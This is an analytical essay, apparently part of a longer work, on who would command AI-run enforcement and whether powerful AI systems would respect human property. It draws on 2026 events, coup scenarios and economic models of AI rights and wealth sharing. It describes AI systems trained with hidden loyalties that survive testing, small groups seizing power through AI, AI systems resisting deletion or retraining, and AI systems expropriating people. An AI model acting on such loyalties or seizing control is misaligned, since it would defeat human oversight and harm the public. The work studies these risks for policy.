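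Companies can also restrict access to their best systems without a government order. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI chose these limits itself and enforced them through user accounts and a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

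A restriction like this makes most property safer as long as it keeps criminals out. It makes the testers' property safer still, since they can look for weaknesses in their own networks before anyone else can. A small bank outside the group has to hope that no thief gets a similar system before it does. OpenAI says it plans to widen access, but the bank can't make the company do so by any particular date.

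The White House tried a gentler approach than it had with Anthropic. On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost in Washington, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

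The companies therefore kept every power listed in the table and accepted some outside scrutiny that they could later end. They may not have had to bargain hard, since Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. An auditor might still discover something that a regulator or a court could act on. But the accord does very little to change who would command automated police, because it gives no one outside the companies a way to switch anything off.

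Refusing a service is also much easier than ruling a country. A company that tried to govern would need data centres, chips, electricity and staff, and most of these are within some state's reach. Police can occupy a site or arrest an executive. A government can cancel licences, freeze bank accounts and refuse visas to foreign engineers. The company's shareholders may also prefer a deal with the government to a fight. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

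The East India Company is the best-known example of a company that ruled territory. By 1803 it governed large parts of India and had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. But it held its powers under a British charter, and its directors lived in London, where Parliament had power over them. Parliament gradually tightened its control, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 it transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

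Under an 1833 law, the company's shareholders received a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes, until 1874. Indian landowners had far less protection. When the company annexed the kingdom of Awadh in 1856, it took many villages from the landlords who had held them. The British state could take command from the company, but it waited a long time to do so, and it protected the owners who had influence in London.

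An AI company might avoid a confrontation by making the government depend on it. Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI that wins three of the nine seats on a council in charge of all American AI development. Apex also supplies the council's security, data analysis and advice. When the president wants to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the council's AI systems predict economic collapse, and he drops the idea. Nobody breaks the law, and the state could still send police to Apex's offices, but its officials never see a reason to. The scenario assumes that nobody else has an AI good enough to notice that the forecast is biased. Independent advisers with comparable systems would make this outcome much less likely.

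If companies controlled who could use automated enforcement, property owners would be safest as good customers of a supplier with competitors. A bank whose guards all ran on one company's model might be unable to protect its vault after a dispute about fees. If there were several suppliers, the bank could switch, as the Pentagon did, but the Pentagon allowed itself six months and a bank under attack would have only minutes. The supplier's rivals would be least safe. A start-up, for example, might not want its designs guarded by machines that a competitor can update.

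Company and state command can also overlap. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. In November a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel only gives advice, and MITRE, the non-profit organisation running it, says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. Still, Musk already controls a satellite network and a very large stock of chips, and he now also helps advise the army on what it will need.

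### If a small group takes command

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by people already inside the government or the army. In the past, plotters have needed only a few fighters, as long as a great many other people did not resist. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they tend to join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already succeeded. In Spain in February 1981, armed officers held the parliament hostage, but King Juan Carlos opposed them on television, most commanders stayed loyal, and the coup collapsed by the next day.

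A robot built to obey one person would do so regardless of who was winning. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a small group take over even a country with strong institutions.

The simplest way for one leader to gain control of automated police and armies is for officials to build AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Officials might do this for ordinary reasons, such as wanting a clear chain of command. If every military robot then treats the president's orders as final, the president can use the robots to stay in office after losing an election. A general or company executive with the same authority over the robots could also use them to take or keep power.

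Loyalty could also be hidden. A developer, or someone who had broken into its computers, might train a system to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person. AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones, so a hidden loyalty could spread from one version to the next. A government might buy such a system, test it, find nothing wrong, and put it in charge of weapons.

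The last danger is exclusive access. If one project's AI became far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, the few people allowed to use it might be able to overpower much larger organisations by hacking into an army's existing robots or secretly building their own. Safety rules can make this worse. OpenAI's limits on Astra, for example, keep dangerous tools away from outsiders but also increase insiders' advantage over them.

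After such a takeover, the property of the group's members would be safe from outsiders but not necessarily from one another, since anyone with the right access could lock the others out. The group's allies would be safe as long as it found them useful. Very rich people outside the group would probably be in the most danger, because they would have the most to take and could pay for a rival takeover attempt. Ordinary people might keep their homes and small savings for years because the group would gain little by taking them, but no court could stop the group from taking them later.

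Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest several safeguards. Developers and governments would agree on rules against using AI for coups and build systems that refuse to help with them. Outside experts would check for hidden loyalties, and strong computer security would make tampering difficult. More than one institution would have access to the most capable systems, so that a parliament or court wouldn't have to rely on a much weaker AI than the president's. Armies would buy from several suppliers and require more than one person to approve the most dangerous orders.

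The dispute over Claude gives some reason to doubt that rules requiring AI systems to refuse certain orders would work. One supplier's limit lasts only until the customer finds another supplier, so every supplier would need the same limit, or a law would have to require it. The Washington ruling also lets the Pentagon exclude a company partly because of restrictions built into its model. A supplier whose system refused only illegal orders would be in a stronger position, because the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses and no more. But a government planning a coup could claim that its orders were lawful, and might be able to exclude any supplier whose systems refused them.

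Buying from several suppliers has an awkward side effect as well. Suppose that each supplier has a 2% chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, a figure chosen only for illustration. If an army buys everything from one supplier, there is a 2% chance that its whole force is compromised. If it buys a quarter from each of four suppliers, and the risks are independent, the chance that the whole force is compromised falls to less than one in a million. But the chance that at least a quarter of it is compromised rises:

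1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Whether an army is better off splitting its robot purchases among four suppliers depends on what a quarter of the robots could do. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country, because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. Splitting the purchases therefore helps only if the other three quarters would quickly fight the quarter that rebelled. The risks also might not be independent if all four suppliers used the same AI tools to write their software.

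Hadshar, who helped write *AI-enabled coups*, acknowledges other weaknesses. People in authority may be able to remove any safeguard once it becomes inconvenient. Even careful testing might miss hidden loyalties, particularly if one company's AI is much more advanced than its inspectors' tools. Very few people work on these problems, so there is little evidence about which safeguards would be effective.

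A coup of this kind may also be unlikely. Coups almost never happen in long-established democracies. Power may stay spread out if competition between developers remains strong or if progress slows enough for the laggards to catch up. Most powerful people would also lose if a rival seized control, so presidents, generals and executives all have a selfish reason to support safeguards, at least while they don't expect to be able to seize control themselves.

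A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong argued that the plotters could lose power to the AI systems they relied on. To replace the people who might have stopped the coup, the plotters would have to give these systems enormous power, with hardly any humans left to keep them in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep control of the country, and the plotters would have no loyal army to take it back.

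## Whether AI systems stronger than the state would respect human property

Suppose AI systems have taken control of a country, nobody can make them do anything, and they are indifferent to people. The economist Henry Thompson argues that such systems might still let people keep part of what they produce, because the systems would gain by it. His example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy or steal it.

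### Punishment and escape

Thompson first considers a government that can still punish an AI. The government could fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, cut off its internet access, or keep a deposit the AI had paid to guarantee good behaviour. An AI that wants zinc will buy it if it expects to be punished for stealing it, so the outcome depends on whether the government would carry out its threat.

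In Thompson's model, the government punishes a theft only if doing so costs less than the loss. If an AI could steal zinc worth 10 and recovering it would cost the government 4, the government would act, so an AI that foresees this trades instead. If recovering the zinc would cost 50, the AI steals it. Real governments often spend more on a prosecution than the thief took, because they want to deter other thieves, but the model has only one theft. Once the AI is strong enough to evade or undo any punishment, the government gains nothing by trying to punish it.

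Thompson imagines several equally strong AI systems, each controlling its own territory. If one of them takes everything, people might move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI will therefore take only as much as people will put up with.

Competition of this kind mostly helps people who can take their skills or assets elsewhere. A skilled engineer can leave, but a farmer can't take his land with him. It also helps only if the rivals want newcomers and don't agree to keep taxes high everywhere.

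### When taxing pays better than stealing

If a single AI rules everywhere, nobody can leave. Thompson applies Olson's theory of the stationary bandit to this case, with the AI choosing between taking everything now and taxing people every year.

Let S be what the AI gains by stealing everything now, T its yearly gain from taxing, and s its yearly gain in all the years after stealing. Its patience, d, is the value today of one unit of income a year from now. A very patient AI has a d close to 1. Taxing forever is worth:

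T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

Stealing now and taking what little people produce afterwards is worth:

S + ds / (1 − d)

The AI taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives:

T ≥ S(1 − d) + ds

and rearranging gives:

d ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, taxing is worth at least as much as stealing if d is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and stealing 145. At d = 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and stealing 120.

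Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a safety proposal to build AI systems that care only about the near future, because in this model such a system takes everything if it is powerful. The proposal's supporters hope that these systems would be less likely to seek power.

But a long life doesn't guarantee a high d. If the AI sees a 20% chance each year of losing control to a rival or a newer model, d can't be above 0.8, no matter how much the AI cares about the future. An AI that could use stolen goods to expand its factories might also prefer to steal. With the numbers above, stealing is better if those factories grow by more than about 19% a year while tax revenue stays flat. This is true even if the AI cares as much about a paperclip made in a thousand years as about one made today, because seizing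 resources early lets it make more paperclips in the end.

Thompson also assumes that T is larger than s, which is reasonable if s is only what robbed and discouraged people still produce. But the AI might put machines on their land, and s would then include whatever the machines earned:

| Yearly gain after stealing (s) | Patience needed to prefer taxing (d) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
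| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | No d below 1 is high enough |

Once machines earn as much from the land as the AI could collect in taxes, patience no longer protects anyone.

Even if taxing people is an AI's best option, it could leave them with very little. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the same model. A patient slave-owning AI would provide food, healthcare and education, but only as far as they raised output. He suggests that an AI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest more. But as with Olson's absolute rulers, nobody could hold the AI to that limit.

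### Payment in advance

In Thompson's worst case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many systems are competing for the same resource, such as zinc. It then has no reason to leave anything to take later. Thompson's answer is for people to demand payment in advance, as the African villagers Leeson studied did.

People move first in this model. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them brings the AI less than it could earn by spending its time elsewhere. It can then ignore them, or pay now for zinc they will make later. It pays if:

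bE ≥ I

E is what the trade is worth to the AI, I is what the AI gains by ignoring people, and b is the discount factor it applies to gains it has to wait for. If E is 50 and I is 40, the AI pays as long as b is at least 0.8. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take the little they have.

The model ends once the zinc changes hands, so the AI can't take back its payment. The model also omits the possibility that the AI could force people to work. Property owners face a worse problem, because people can withhold only what they haven't made yet. A miner can refuse to dig, but a homeowner whose house is already built can't withhold the work of building it. Payment in advance could therefore give people an income without protecting their savings.

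Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, they can't escape from it, and the AI is impatient. But to keep anything, people also need to make something that the AI wants and can't get more easily without them.

### What people's work would be worth

Thompson defends this premise in a footnote. He supposes that the AI is better than people at everything, including making zinc. Its computing power might still be more valuable for designing spacecraft or tiny machines, so it would gain by leaving zinc production to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and use it to explain why a rich country imports goods it could make more efficiently at home.

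*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops the argument much further. It gives the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves.

But an AI, unlike Alice, can copy itself. Suppose another copy costs $2 an hour to run and, like Alice, takes half an hour to do the tax return. The copy could do it for $1, so Betty's help is worth at most $1 to the AI, however valuable its other projects are. This holds only if the AI can get more chips at that price. If chips are scarce, the AI has to take half an hour of computing from another project, and Betty's help could again be worth hundreds of dollars.

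Salib and Goldstein accept that copying removes the shortage of time, but think the outcome depends on what else is scarce. An AI short of chips could pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power stations and leave them without electricity. Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might end its energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and be short of chips again.

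Comparative advantage explains why two sides gain from trading when each keeps its own land and energy, but it doesn't show that the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking what the other side has. This limit of the theory matters more here than copying does.

A very rough calculation suggests how much those resources might be worth to an AI. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person. Solar farms on that much land would produce perhaps 60 kilowatts on average, enough to run about 50 of today's AI chips, which together perform around 10¹⁷ operations a second. Restrepo's range for a human brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, so those chips could match the computing of anywhere from a tenth of a brain to a hundred brains. If chips became a hundred times as efficient, the same land could power the equivalent of at least ten brains, even at the top of Restrepo's range.

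This calculation ignores the cost of the panels and chips and the option of using deserts first. Much pasture is also too steep for solar farms. But the calculation suggests that people's output could be worth less than the resources they occupy, even while their work had some value.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But if the AI needs nothing from them, it is hard to see what they could offer it.

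### Giving AI systems legal rights

Another approach is to give AI systems their own reasons to protect the law. In the 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether they share a legal system. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly wants neighbours who respect her property. Hanson thought people could do well if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as among themselves.

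Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author, makes a similar comparison. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it to support old people, including millionaires. She pays because the alternatives are to break the law or leave the country, though she might do one of those if the rate were 99%. Patel thinks AI systems might support people for the same reason. But pensioners also have votes, which weakens the comparison.

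Salib and Goldstein built a formal model of how legal rights for AI systems could prevent a war between them and people. Today an AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. A capable AI would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to attack before it did. The model gives each side these payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
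|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because after a successful attack no court would be left to hear the losing side's claim. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would help, because people could later revoke it.

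One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. For example, an AI could invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In the proposal's model, each side gains 3 units per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001 units, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. With these payoffs, that isn't always true. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − d) today, where d is now the discount factor from one trade to the next. This reaches 5,000 only if d is at least 0.9994, and with a lower d, no number of trades is enough. If the trades happen daily, 0.9994 is equivalent to a yearly d of about 0.80, which is quite plausible, but if they happen once a year, hardly anyone would be patient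 enough. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs only to illustrate the idea, so it is sensible to conclude only that trade has to be frequent and valuable.

Each side also has to trust the other, because a side that trades while the other attacks ends up with nothing. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, it is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is below about 0.1%, but raising its value to 15,000 lifts that threshold to 91%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights while AI systems are still weak, as evidence that people intend to keep trading.

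There is some evidence that trade reduces violence. One study found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither study involves a side strong enough to take whatever it wanted.

People could also avoid war with AI systems and still lose most of their property. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. But suppose the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%. They could expect about 98% from fighting, and people could expect about 1%. A peaceful division could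 still be better for both sides, but people would have to give up at least 98% of everything to get it.

Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AI rights to apply to systems of roughly human ability, which could seriously hurt people but would risk losing a war. They suggest ways to keep such systems from becoming much stronger, such as denying them the right to improve or copy themselves freely. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked, which would hurt the AI systems more than people. If the first systems to qualify for rights are already too strong to resist, Salib and Goldstein think people would die whether or not they granted those rights.

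### Whether AI systems would fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to avoid assuming that people have anything to trade. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In his proposal, AI systems with stable goals of their own could refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. People could own almost anything except the AI systems, and might do no work.

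His argument has four main premises:

1. AI systems will need secure property in order to work and trade with one another.
2. If they took everything people own, they would have reason to fear that others would later do the same to them.
3. That fear would cost them more than people's property is worth.
4. They could not easily agree on a rule that excluded people and nobody else.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Assadi uses Russia after the 1917 revolution to show how much an economy depends on secure property. The Bolsheviks seized land and factories and requisitioned grain, and he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused some of this decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work they needed, which would not be true of AI systems that seized the savings of people who had stopped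 working.

Assadi's best-known example is Alaska. Property there, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't because everyone else would then wonder whether their own property would be taken next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

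Filan objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans and do useful work, while people in this future would produce nothing. On Filan's view, AI systems could take property from anyone who had stopped being useful without threatening anyone still working. Assadi replied that AI systems that are useful now will later become obsolete too. If there were three kinds of AI system, for example, the weakest would expect newer models to replace it soon. It would want to keep its savings, so it would oppose a rule that let others take property from anyone obsolete.

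An AI might avoid this fate if someone kept upgrading it. Assadi replied that people might be upgraded too, but Filan thought it would be much easier to design an AI for upgrades than to alter an evolved brain.

The most advanced AI systems might never become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they would still depend on weaker systems, which might strike or demand higher wages after seeing what happened to people. Filan pointed out that the strongest systems could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker systems' computers. Assadi said the weaker systems could destroy those computers first, which is easier than destroying land. He also expects small, cheap models to remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strong systems would only have to build more of them.

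A simple calculation shows how much fear it would take to stop a seizure. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AI systems would divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. The seizure would multiply each system's wealth by 1/(1 − h). Suppose it would also increase each system's own risk of later losing everything by r. Ignoring the costs of fighting, and if the systems are indifferent to risk, the seizure pays only if:

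r < h

An extra risk of just over 5% is enough to deter a seizure if people own 5% of everything, but the extra risk would have to be above 90% if they own 90%. Assadi's argument therefore works best when people own a small part of a huge economy, and works badly if AI systems become strong while people still own nearly everything, as they do today.

### Rules that leave people out

AI systems could take human property without endangering their own if they could all rely on a rule that protected every AI but no human. Assadi thinks they would find it difficult to agree on such a rule. Even perfectly rational parties often fail to reach agreements, because they hide what they know and can't guarantee what they will do later. Some researchers expect AI systems to solve this by inspecting each other's code, but the weights of a neural network are very hard to interpret, even for the AI itself.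 Two systems could also build a third one to enforce their agreement, but either might hide a back door in it.

Although these are good reasons to doubt that AI systems would coordinate perfectly, they might not need perfect coordination to exclude people. Telling a human from an AI is usually easy, and a rule that everyone can apply is easier to agree on than one that depends on judging who is still useful. Assadi responds that giving AI systems property would make the division between them and people less important, because some AI systems would have more in common with their human business partners than with rival systems. He argues that denying them rights would give all AI systems the same grievance, and compares this to slave revolts such as the one in Haiti, after which the country's new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

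Assadi also concedes that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined, since it would have no equals to worry about. The usual account of how this would happen is that AI systems improve themselves explosively without needing more chips. Assadi gives that a 5% to 10% chance, a personal estimate based on data he calls extremely noisy.

Filan raised the possibility that AI systems might treat people as people treat animals. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer, whereas AI systems can talk to people. An ice-cream seller on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's contracts and software, yet Amazon doesn't take his money. But police and courts protect the seller, and they are stronger than Amazon.

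Pigs are a harder case for the argument, because people kill them without worrying that this might teach future AI systems how to treat people. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about being replaced by something more capable, while AI systems will know that newer ones are coming. He added that the argument might lead him to become vegetarian again.

States have often taken one group's property while leaving everyone else's secure. By the late 1820s the Cherokees had a written constitution, many successful farms and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to move west. Perhaps 4,000 of them died. Courts continued to uphold the settlers' titles, and there is little sign that other white Americans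 stopped investing for fear of being next.

Assadi blames this removal on racism and on a lack of police who could keep settlers off Cherokee land. He also argues that it was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them became more expensive. This may be true for the country as a whole, but the burden of those wars fell mostly on taxpayers and soldiers, while the settlers got the land. A group of AI systems might likewise gain from seizing human property even if this left AI systems in general worse off.

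Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of a total expropriation that served the interests of those who carried it out. British colonists killed many of the island's people in a short war in the early nineteenth century and moved most of the survivors to a settlement where disease killed many more. Descendants of the island's people still live in Tasmania. Assadi thinks such expropriations happen mainly when a much stronger society suddenly meets one with a separate legal system. He notes that some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and he expects AI systems that develop gradually under human law to behave more like Amazon than like the colonists.

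Sharing a legal system doesn't always protect people, however. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Many had to sell their farms, shops and boats within days for far less than they were worth. Other Americans' property remained as secure as before. After the war the law protected them again, and Congress eventually paid some compensation, but by then most of the farms and shops had new owners.

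### Losing property lawfully

AI systems could take most of what people own without breaking the law. A legislature they influenced could tax farmland and houses heavily and computers lightly. The law wouldn't mention people, and AI systems with no use for farms or houses would lose little from it. A reader of Patel's essay raised the related possibility that AI systems might go to court to challenge the payments that support people, and win.

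Assadi's examples suggest such taxes could coexist with secure property. He describes property rights in the Nordic countries, which tax heavily, as extremely secure. His proposal is meant to prevent violent robberies, so he could accept that people might lose a good deal through taxation without giving up the argument. The obsolete AI systems he describes would oppose a general tax on idle wealth, since they would have to pay it too, but they would have less reason to oppose a tax that fell only on things people need.

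Owners can also be safe from high taxes without political power. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. They attribute this to the benefits of trading with those companies. People who produced nothing wouldn't have this kind of protection.

The proposal would itself take property from AI companies, which would no longer own their models. Filan asked why anyone would then pay to build one. Assadi suggested that companies could train AI systems to hand over their wages voluntarily, or that the law could give the maker a share of what its AI earned. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could probably also train it to respect people's property, so giving AIs rights would hardly be needed. Assadi thinks the rights would matter later, when many generations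 of AI had drifted from the values of the first.

Ordinary prices could harm people as much as taxes, because richer AI systems could outbid them for things in limited supply. Some people would gain at first. A family with a house beside a power station might sell the land to a data centre operator for a hundred times what they paid. A tenant in the same street would get nothing from the sale and would have to bid against the operator for electricity and somewhere to live.

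## How plans to share AI wealth depend on enforcement

A tenant who has no savings and can't find paid work needs an income from somebody else. Trammell, who has since joined the research organisation Epoch AI, and his colleague Anson Ho compare the main plans for providing one in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). They sort the plans by how much control each gives people over the capital as well as the income from it.

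Under a universal basic income, the government collects taxes and sends everyone cash. Private owners keep the capital, and recipients influence it only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those owners. Some plans would provide free food, housing and other services instead of cash, but private owners would still control the capital.

A public wealth fund gives people slightly more control. The state owns shares, votes at shareholders' meetings, and either pays out the dividends or spends them on public services. It keeps its claim to dividends even if a company moves abroad, where the state might not be able to tax it. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves and receive the dividends without the government's help.

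Trammell and Ho also consider two extremes. In one, the owners of the robots give money away. In the other, citizens own particular machines and hold a "kill switch" that can shut them down.

| Plan | Who controls the assets | Who must keep paying | Who could stop the payments | What recipients could do | How someone could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | The owners | The owners | The owners | Complain | Stop giving |
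| Cash from taxes | The owners | Taxpayers, then the government | The government, or taxpayers it can't reach | Vote, protest, or sue if the law entitles them to the money | Change the budget |
| Public wealth fund | The fund's managers, under the government | Companies, then the fund | Companies, the managers or the government | Vote, sue, or perhaps elect the managers | Redirect the income, or change the law to take the capital |
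| Capital for individuals | Company managers, subject to shareholders' votes | Companies | Company managers, or a government that seizes the shares | Vote as shareholders, sue or sell | Tax or seize millions of holdings |
| Capital with kill switches | Company managers and the citizens with switches | Companies | Anyone who can disable the switches | Shut down machines | Disable the switches or build other machines |

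Taking shares from millions of people should be politically harder than cutting one line in a budget, but the practical difference is smaller. In the United States, a single depository holds most listed shares on behalf of brokers and their customers. A government that controlled the depository could freeze all of those shares within hours.

Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect a state to stop paying a basic income once people's work has lost its value, since rich countries already support pensioners. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. This explains why a single cheat has to pay, but not why the rich as a group would keep funding the system. Robot owners could enforce annual donations on one another in much the same way, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who would rely on that, because the owners might renegotiate.

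People who wanted more security could use a cash income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might buy them instead: many people might save too little, a large fund could invest more cheaply, and widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones.

### A fund that owns a fifth of AI companies

Suppose a country has 100 million adults and AI companies worth $50 trillion, which pay 4% of their value in dividends each year. A public fund owns a fifth of their shares, so it receives $400 billion a year, or $4,000 for each adult. (These numbers are invented.) The government then runs short of money and wants half of the fund's income.

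If people have only a right to a monthly payment, the government can cut it from $333 to $167 in the next budget. Recipients can vote against the government or sue, but a court can help only if the law promised them a particular amount.

If people elect the fund's managers, the government has to persuade a majority of the managers or change the law. That gives recipients some warning and an organisation that can argue for them. But elections don't protect minorities, because a 60% majority could vote to exclude everyone else and raise its own payments from $4,000 to about $6,700.

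If each person instead holds a tradable share in the fund, it is worth $100,000 and its owner can sell it before the government acts. But buyers can see the danger too. If investors want a 4% return and expect a 5% chance of confiscation each year, they will pay only about $44,000:

4,000 / (0.04 + 0.05) ≈ 44,000

If people can sell their shares in the fund, those who notice that the government is becoming dangerous can sell before the price falls, as long as they can put the money somewhere safer. But people could also sell their only source of income. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs for very little, and a few investors gained control of valuable firms. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from leaving the fund if the government became dangerous.

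The companies could stop the payments in all three versions. The other shareholders hold 80% of the votes and could choose directors who paid no dividends. The directors could also issue new shares cheaply to their allies, and doubling the number of shares would cut the fund's stake from 20% to 10%. A court could forbid this. The fund's managers would have the staff and money to sue, while a person with a tiny holding would probably have to join with others to do so.

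Kill switches are meant to work without a court. Trammell and Ho compare using them to going on strike, except that people withdraw the machines' work instead of their own. Suppose citizens could shut down the fifth of the machines that their fund owns. If the output of the remaining machines grew by 15% a year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. A government with large enough reserves could wait that long. It might also order the switches disabled before citizens could use them. A foreign hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down a hospital's computers. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that badly designed switches would be extremely dangerous, and offer the idea mainly as an example of direct control.

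### Which taxes would still work

Taxes on wages would raise little after AGI, so Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* recommends taxing consumption instead, for as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, a steady consumption tax doesn't discourage investment, because it takes the same share whether people spend their money now or later.

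A consumption tax in effect taxes wealth that people already have. If a 100% tax doubles all prices, an owner with $1 million can buy goods worth only $500,000, as if the government had taken half her fortune in a one-time tax. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, an extremely high consumption tax could make everyone's consumption almost equal without slowing growth, if the government shared the revenue equally.

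Consumption taxes have limits in practice. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its current tax revenue. Much higher rates would lead people to evade the tax or make more things at home. A rich family whose robots grew its food and built its furniture, like the one in Carvalho's scenario, would buy little and so owe little consumption tax.

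Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing rents, which are returns above the minimum that would make an investment worthwhile. Land, radio frequencies and monopolies can earn them. In theory, taxing rents heavily doesn't discourage useful investment, but officials may struggle to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky project that succeeded.

Even a high consumption tax would raise little if owners reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems used most of the output for their own purposes. For that case Korinek and Lockwood propose a yearly tax on AI capital. They compare it to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking too much now leaves less to take later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is:

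t = 1 − β

Here β is how much people value wellbeing next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the best tax rate is 4%. In another version, people value future gains less because they will be much richer by then anyway, and the best rate is about 11%. If AI capital would grow 20% a year untaxed, the 11% tax at first raises almost three times as much as the 4% tax. But capital grows about 7% a year under the 11% tax and 15% under the 4% tax, so after 14 years the 4% tax raises more per year.

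In this model, an AI entity owns all the capital in the economy and pays whatever rate people choose, although nothing in the model forces it to. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* depends on a similar assumption. The post recommends letting AI systems own property, then taxing large fortunes "whether held by humans or AIs". It argues that if these rights more than doubled output, people would be better off even if AI systems consumed half of everything, but this is true only if people can collect the other half.

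### Token taxes

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell. If the tax were 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the customer's government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage production. Korinek and Lockwood also support taxing tokens in this way, but would mostly wait to tax chips and robots until AI systems dominate the economy.

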